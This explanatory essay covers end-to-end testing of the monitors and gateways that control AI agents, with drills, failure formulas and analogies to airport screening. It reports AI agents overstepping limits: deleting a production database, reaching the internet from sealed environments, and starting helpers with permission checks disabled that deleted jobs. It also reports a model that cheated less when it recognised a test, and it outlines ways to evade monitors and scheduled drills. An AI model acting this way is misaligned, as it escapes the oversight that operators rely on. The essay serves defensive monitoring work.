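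Deterrence carries over poorly from people to AI agents. Sharp's prison sentence and the $1,590,487 he had to repay may discourage other administrators. A company can shut an agent down, but it has no good reason to expect the threat of shutdown to restrain the agent, and another copy can be running within seconds.

An employer can screen a person by checking for a criminal record. Both Akhter brothers, for example, had pleaded guilty to computer crimes in 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. A new model has no past to look up, but testers can put it through thousands of situations before it gets any access, far more than any job applicant would accept. The results are useful only if the model behaves the same way at work as in the tests.

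The largest difference between people and AI agents concerns collusion. If one administrator in 200 is dishonest, independently of the others, the chance that two particular administrators are both dishonest is 1 in 40,000, which is why rules that require two people are so effective. Agents running on the same model are not independent in this way. If the model tends to disable a certain kind of monitor in a certain situation, every copy in that situation may do it, and a copy asked to approve the action may see nothing wrong, even if the two never exchange a message. A company that replaces both people in a two-person rule with copies of one model can therefore no longer assume that the two will act independently.

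Controls that act before a change matter more when the change can be made quickly. Muneeb Akhter deleted about 96 databases in 56 minutes, which gave the contractor some time to notice and cut the connection. The PocketOS agent erased a production database in nine seconds. Prior approval and locked settings work equally well at either speed, but notices and alerts are much less useful against an agent unless an automatic limit slows it down.

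In other respects, a company can control agents more tightly than people. It can give an agent access for a single task, record everything it does and replace it halfway through. Employees would find this intolerable, and many could not do their jobs that way. But programs for detecting human insiders often look for a grievance, money trouble or a recent dismissal. An agent that removes a monitor while tidying up code will show none of these signs, so the company has to watch the monitoring settings themselves.

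## Testing the whole path

To find out whether a "block" will stop a deletion, the ticket company has to attempt a deletion that the monitor should block and see whether the gateway refuses it. Inspecting the monitoring settings, even every day, is not enough. Most published tests of AI monitoring check only the monitor's output.

OpenAI and Anthropic test the monitors that review their internal agents with synthetic attacks, which are records written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* notes that Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged these records, but not how many reached a human reviewer. Later filters can discard a record that the monitor flagged correctly. The blogger thezvi (2026) describes one such filter in *Anthropic Risk Report*. It cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two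 cases it also discarded most of the attacks the monitor had caught. Anthropic needs some filter of this kind because its researchers read only about 50 cases a week.

In 2014, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported a similar omission at airports. Some body scanners mark anomalies on the outline of a passenger, and an officer then has to resolve each one. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) left the officers out when it assessed how well these scanners performed.

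### Four high figures and a lower total

The path stops a harmful action only if the monitor detects it (D), the gateway applies the verdict to the right action (B), the verdict arrives in time (T) and the gateway carries it out (C). The end-to-end probability is

P(stopped) = P(D) × P(B | D) × P(T | D, B) × P(C | D, B, T)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each figure counts only the actions that passed every earlier step. The calculation below uses invented figures for the ticket company.

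| Step | Success rate | Actions still on course, out of 1,000 harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 95% | 950 |
| Bound to the right action | 98% | 931 |
| Delivered in time | 92% | 857 |
| Carried out | 96% | 822 |

The path stops 82% of harmful actions and lets 178 through, though testing the monitor alone would lead us to expect only 50. A perfect monitor would raise the share stopped to only 87%. Setting the gateway to fail closed would raise it to 89%, because a late "block" would then do no harm and the third figure would become 100%.

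The four figures have to come from the same kind of action. If the company measures delivery on ordinary requests, it may find that 99% of verdicts arrive in time. But if harmful actions tend to be in long requests, which a language model takes longer to judge, fewer of the verdicts on them will arrive in time, and the formula should use that lower figure.

### One cause, several failures

Multiplying separately measured success rates also gives the wrong answer when one cause disables several steps. If delivery and enforcement each fail 5% of the time, multiplying gives 0.95 × 0.95, or about a 90% success rate for the whole path. But if the same overloaded server causes both failures, they happen together, and the path succeeds 95% of the time.

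Multiplying gave too pessimistic an estimate in that case, but it gives a far too optimistic one for safeguards that are supposed to back each other up. If blocking and logging each fail independently of each other 1% of the time, an action gets through unrecorded 0.01% of the time. If a single switch turns off both, this happens 1% of the time, 100 times as often.

*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that a switch meant for internal use turned off the filters that should block help with biological weapons on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. It also turned off the recording of flagged conversations. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had some 133 million exchanges with the models there. Anthropic later had a model search the saved transcripts. After setting aside its own teams'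 work and deliberate tests, staff read the remaining 62 flagged transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse.

A harmless test request from a contractor's account could have exposed the problem, because the model would have answered without a record appearing. But a test plan based on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report would have skipped these platforms, because the report had not treated them as a source of risk. The ticket company should therefore use the database's list of accounts to decide which routes to test, not the monitor's list of what it covers.

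### A drill from start to finish

An end-to-end drill uses the ordinary route to send a harmless action that the monitor must block. The ticket company could add a decoy table of invented customers to its production database and run the drill as follows.

1. A tester gives the table a name containing a random code. The code marks the drill, but only the tester and the outside auditor know what it means. The auditor also receives a note of the expected result.
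2. At a random time, a test program uses the agent's account to ask the gateway to delete the table.
3. The tester compares what happened with the note.
4. The test program asks for something the monitor should allow, such as deleting a single row of the decoy table.

| What to check | Right result | What a wrong result may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The monitor issues a "block". | The monitor misjudged the deletion. |
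| Message | The gateway gets the verdict in time, with a valid signature and a matching hash. | A queue lost or delayed the verdict, or a program attached it to another call. |
| Refusal | The decoy table still exists. | The gateway is in trial mode. |
| Alert | The administrator on call and the auditor both respond. | Somebody removed a recipient, or nobody reads the alerts. |
| Gateway's log | It contains the "block", the refusal and the permitted deletion. | The log is losing entries. |
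| Database's log | It contains the permitted deletion and no attempt to delete the table. | A call bypassed the gateway, or the log has stopped. |

The drill needs the fourth step, the permitted deletion, because a gateway that refuses everything would pass the other steps. A database log that stopped working last week would also show no attempt to delete the table. If the permitted deletion succeeds and appears in the log, the test has ruled out both failures.

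The tester can repeat the drill with the monitor disconnected to confirm that the gateway fails closed. A similar drill can check a test environment that should have no internet access. A small program inside the environment tries to fetch a harmless outside page, and the environment passes only if the attempt fails. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* acknowledges that the company had relied largely on how such environments were configured and had needed a process for verifying that they were sealed. By then, Claude models had reached the internet from some of them.

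### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airports have drilled their security staff for many years. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. If the officer at the screen presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied almost 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the X-ray check. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the fictional threats, a typical difference between colleagues, had almost 50% higher odds of finding a real item. But screeners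 found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the fictional ones. The scores are therefore useful for comparing screeners or following a trend, but they overstate the share of real threats found.

A reliable score also requires many images. In the earlier periods, about 100 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. In the last half-year, 189 were needed because most screeners scored so high that their scores differed little. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%. Similarly, a company whose path passes every drill should use harder drills.

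Some of the images look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners on images from a working airport. In about one image in six, the threat was poorly aligned with the objects around it, which made it easier to spot. They estimate that without this flaw screeners would miss 12.8% of threats instead of 11.7%, so in this study the lack of realism made detection look only slightly better than it was.

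Drills may also keep people alert. In laboratory experiments reported in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter that was rarely present, and they missed it less often when the researchers mixed in extra trials that contained it. The benefit depended on how closely the extra targets matched the real ones. Reading alerts is very different from searching for a letter, but the result is a reason to vary the drills, because an administrator who has only had drills about deletions may be no better prepared for a wrong refund.

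Threat image projection tests only the inspection of the X-ray image, while covert tests can also include the hand search of the bag. Buser and colleagues warn that people who see threats only as inserted images may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that there is no fictional threat.

Test results need a reliable path too. In 2016, GAO found that some US airports had not sent their projection results to TSA's national database, because of incompatible software and the lack of an automatic upload. GAO also reported that TSA itself had judged the pass rates from one of its covert testing programmes unreliable.

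### How often to test

A valve stuck open seems to work until somebody tries to close it. Factories therefore run proof tests, regular checks for dangerous failures that stay hidden in normal operation. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that such a failure may last until the next test or real emergency. Similarly, a gateway left in trial mode seems to work until it has to block something.

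Suppose hidden failures occur at a rate λ and the company tests every *T*. The chance of a failure between two tests is about λ*T*. On average it happens halfway through and lasts for *T*/2, so the average probability of failure on demand is

PFDavg ≈ λ*T* / 2

*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, limits this formula to functions that are needed no more than once a year and no more than twice per test interval. It also assumes that repairs are quick compared with the interval. A block on deleting the entire customer table could meet these conditions, but a block on doubtful refunds would not, because it is needed every day.

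If something silently disables the block once in five years, λ is 0.2 a year. With yearly tests, the average is 0.2 × 1 / 2, or 10%. With monthly tests, it is 0.2 × (1/12) / 2, or about 0.8%. The company could also add a second safeguard, such as a rule inside the database, so that either one can stop the deletion. How much this helps depends on how often a single event disables both safeguards, which is called a common-cause failure.

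| Tests | One safeguard | Two, with no common causes | Two, with 10% of failures disabling both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 10% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| Monthly | 0.8% | 0.009% | 0.09% |

The last two columns follow from a formula in Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg* (2021), a paper from a maker of industrial control systems. If β is the share of failures that disable both safeguards, and the tests find every failure, then

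PFDavg ≈ ((1 − β)λ*T*)² / 3 + βλ*T* / 2

The left term covers two separate failures, and the right term covers common causes. In the monthly case with a β of 10%, common causes account for more than 90% of the total. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would therefore barely help, but removing a shared password or configuration file could help a great deal.

Multiplying the two yearly averages, 10% × 10%, gives 1%, which is too low. The formula gives the 1.3% in the table because it accounts for timing. Even without a common cause, both safeguards are most likely to be broken just before the test. Testing them on different dates reduces this effect.

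Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call it overly optimistic for many applications to assume that a test reveals every hidden failure, because a thorough test can be impractical or even dangerous. Yokogawa's formula for a single safeguard allows for this. If the tests can find a share *C* of the failures, and the others stay hidden for the whole service life *L*, then

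PFDavg ≈ *C*λ*T* / 2 + (1 − *C*)λ*L* / 2

With monthly drills, a *C* of 90% and a gateway that runs for five years, the result is 0.75% + 5%, or almost 6%. That is about seven times the figure for perfect tests. Repeating the same drill more often cannot bring it below 5%, so the company also has to change what it tests. The defect in Oathpost's hook affected only extremely large numbers, so a drill with ordinary arguments would have missed it every time.

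### How much a clean record proves

If the path fails each drill with probability *p*, independently, the chance of *n* drills without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, which is the highest failure rate that the clean record leaves reasonably plausible. For large *n* it is close to

3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

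| Drills without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time at one drill a month | Time at ten drills a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 1 year | About a day |
| 300 | 1% | 25 years | 30 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 years | 300 days |

For 12 drills the rule gives 25%, and the exact calculation gives 22%. A year of perfect monthly drills therefore proves very little about the failure rate. The company can automate the drill up to the gateway's refusal and run that part ten times a day, but it can't send its administrator ten false emergencies a day, so it will always have less evidence about people than about software.

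A single failure in *n* drills raises the bound to about 4.7 / *n*. Once staff fix the cause, the count of drills restarts at zero because the repaired path is a new system, though they will be tempted to disregard the failure instead. Running many drills in one afternoon can show that the path works that day, but somebody may change a setting the next day, and the change could stay hidden until the next drill.

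### What drills miss

These formulas treat failures as random. An insider who knows that the company tests on the first Monday of the month can put the gateway into trial mode on Tuesday and restore it on Sunday, and no drill will fail. Drills at random times can still miss a short bypass. One drill a day has a 4% chance of catching a one-hour bypass, and ten a day have a 34% chance. Having the settings store send a notice of every change would be a better defence against this insider.

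Results can also depend on whether a model recognises the test. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue reward on its tasks. thezvi reports that, on coding problems it could not solve honestly, this model cheated significantly less when the setup described the task as a test for cheating, and often reasoned that it was expected not to cheat. In the ticket company's drill, a separate program sends the request, so the agent's behaviour does not affect the result. But the monitor may also be a language model, and could judge an obvious decoy more strictly than a real deletion. Testers can make this less likely by building drills from real past requests with invented customers. GovAI likewise says that results from synthetic attacks are informative only if the attacks resemble real ones.

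A drill can also do damage. A tester may mute the alerts so that nobody is woken at night, or exempt the test program from a rule, and then forget to undo the change. A forgotten switch can go unnoticed for eleven months, as Anthropic's flag did, although that flag was for internal use and not for a test. The company can give every test setting an expiry time, compare hashes of the settings from before and after the drill, and finish with another drill under normal conditions.

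### Figures to publish

Customers and auditors cannot run these drills, so they depend on what the operator publishes. A single coverage figure can hide the weakest part. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists the shares of internal traffic that Anthropic's monitors examine.

| Internal traffic | Share examined |
|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | All |
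| Other outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Tool calls with a possible impact, from common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, not consistently |

According to rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. A monitor that examines a random 0.2% of actions has an 18% chance of examining at least one of 100 harmful actions (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰).

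The table omits some work. One employee, whose use of AI nobody logged or monitored, gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started helpers with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff discovered the helpers only because they noticed the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm it.

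The ticket company could publish the following figures every quarter. The results are invented.

| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Share of work covered, by type of action | Deletions 100%, refunds 100%, emails 62% |
| End-to-end drills | 900 run, 2 failed, both because of late verdicts |
| Time from a harmful action to its detection | Median 40 seconds, longest 9 days |
| Time from verdict to confirmed stop | Median 4 seconds, longest 95 seconds |
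| Unexplained log gaps | 3 among 41,000 refunds compared with the payment provider's statement |
| Time without blocking | 6 hours of overrides, none in trial mode |

A company should report the longest times alongside the medians because one slow stop can allow more harm than a thousand quick ones prevent. It should also report detection and stopping times separately because they can differ enormously. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July 2026, the day it began reviewing the transcripts for incidents, but the earliest incidents dated from April. The number of log gaps means little without the number of entries compared, since a company that compares no entries will find no gaps.

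Where people review flagged actions, GovAI recommends publishing the share of synthetic attacks that reach a reviewer and the share of those that the reviewer escalates. For the ticket company, these figures would show whether the administrator acts on alerts or closes them unread.

Publishing a list of uncovered actions would help anyone who wants to avoid the monitor, including an agent that reads it. Anthropic withheld the specific weaknesses of its monitoring from the public version of its report for this reason. The ticket company can publish totals by type of action and give the details to its auditor. The auditor should also see the drills, because the company could raise its published pass rate by choosing easier ones.
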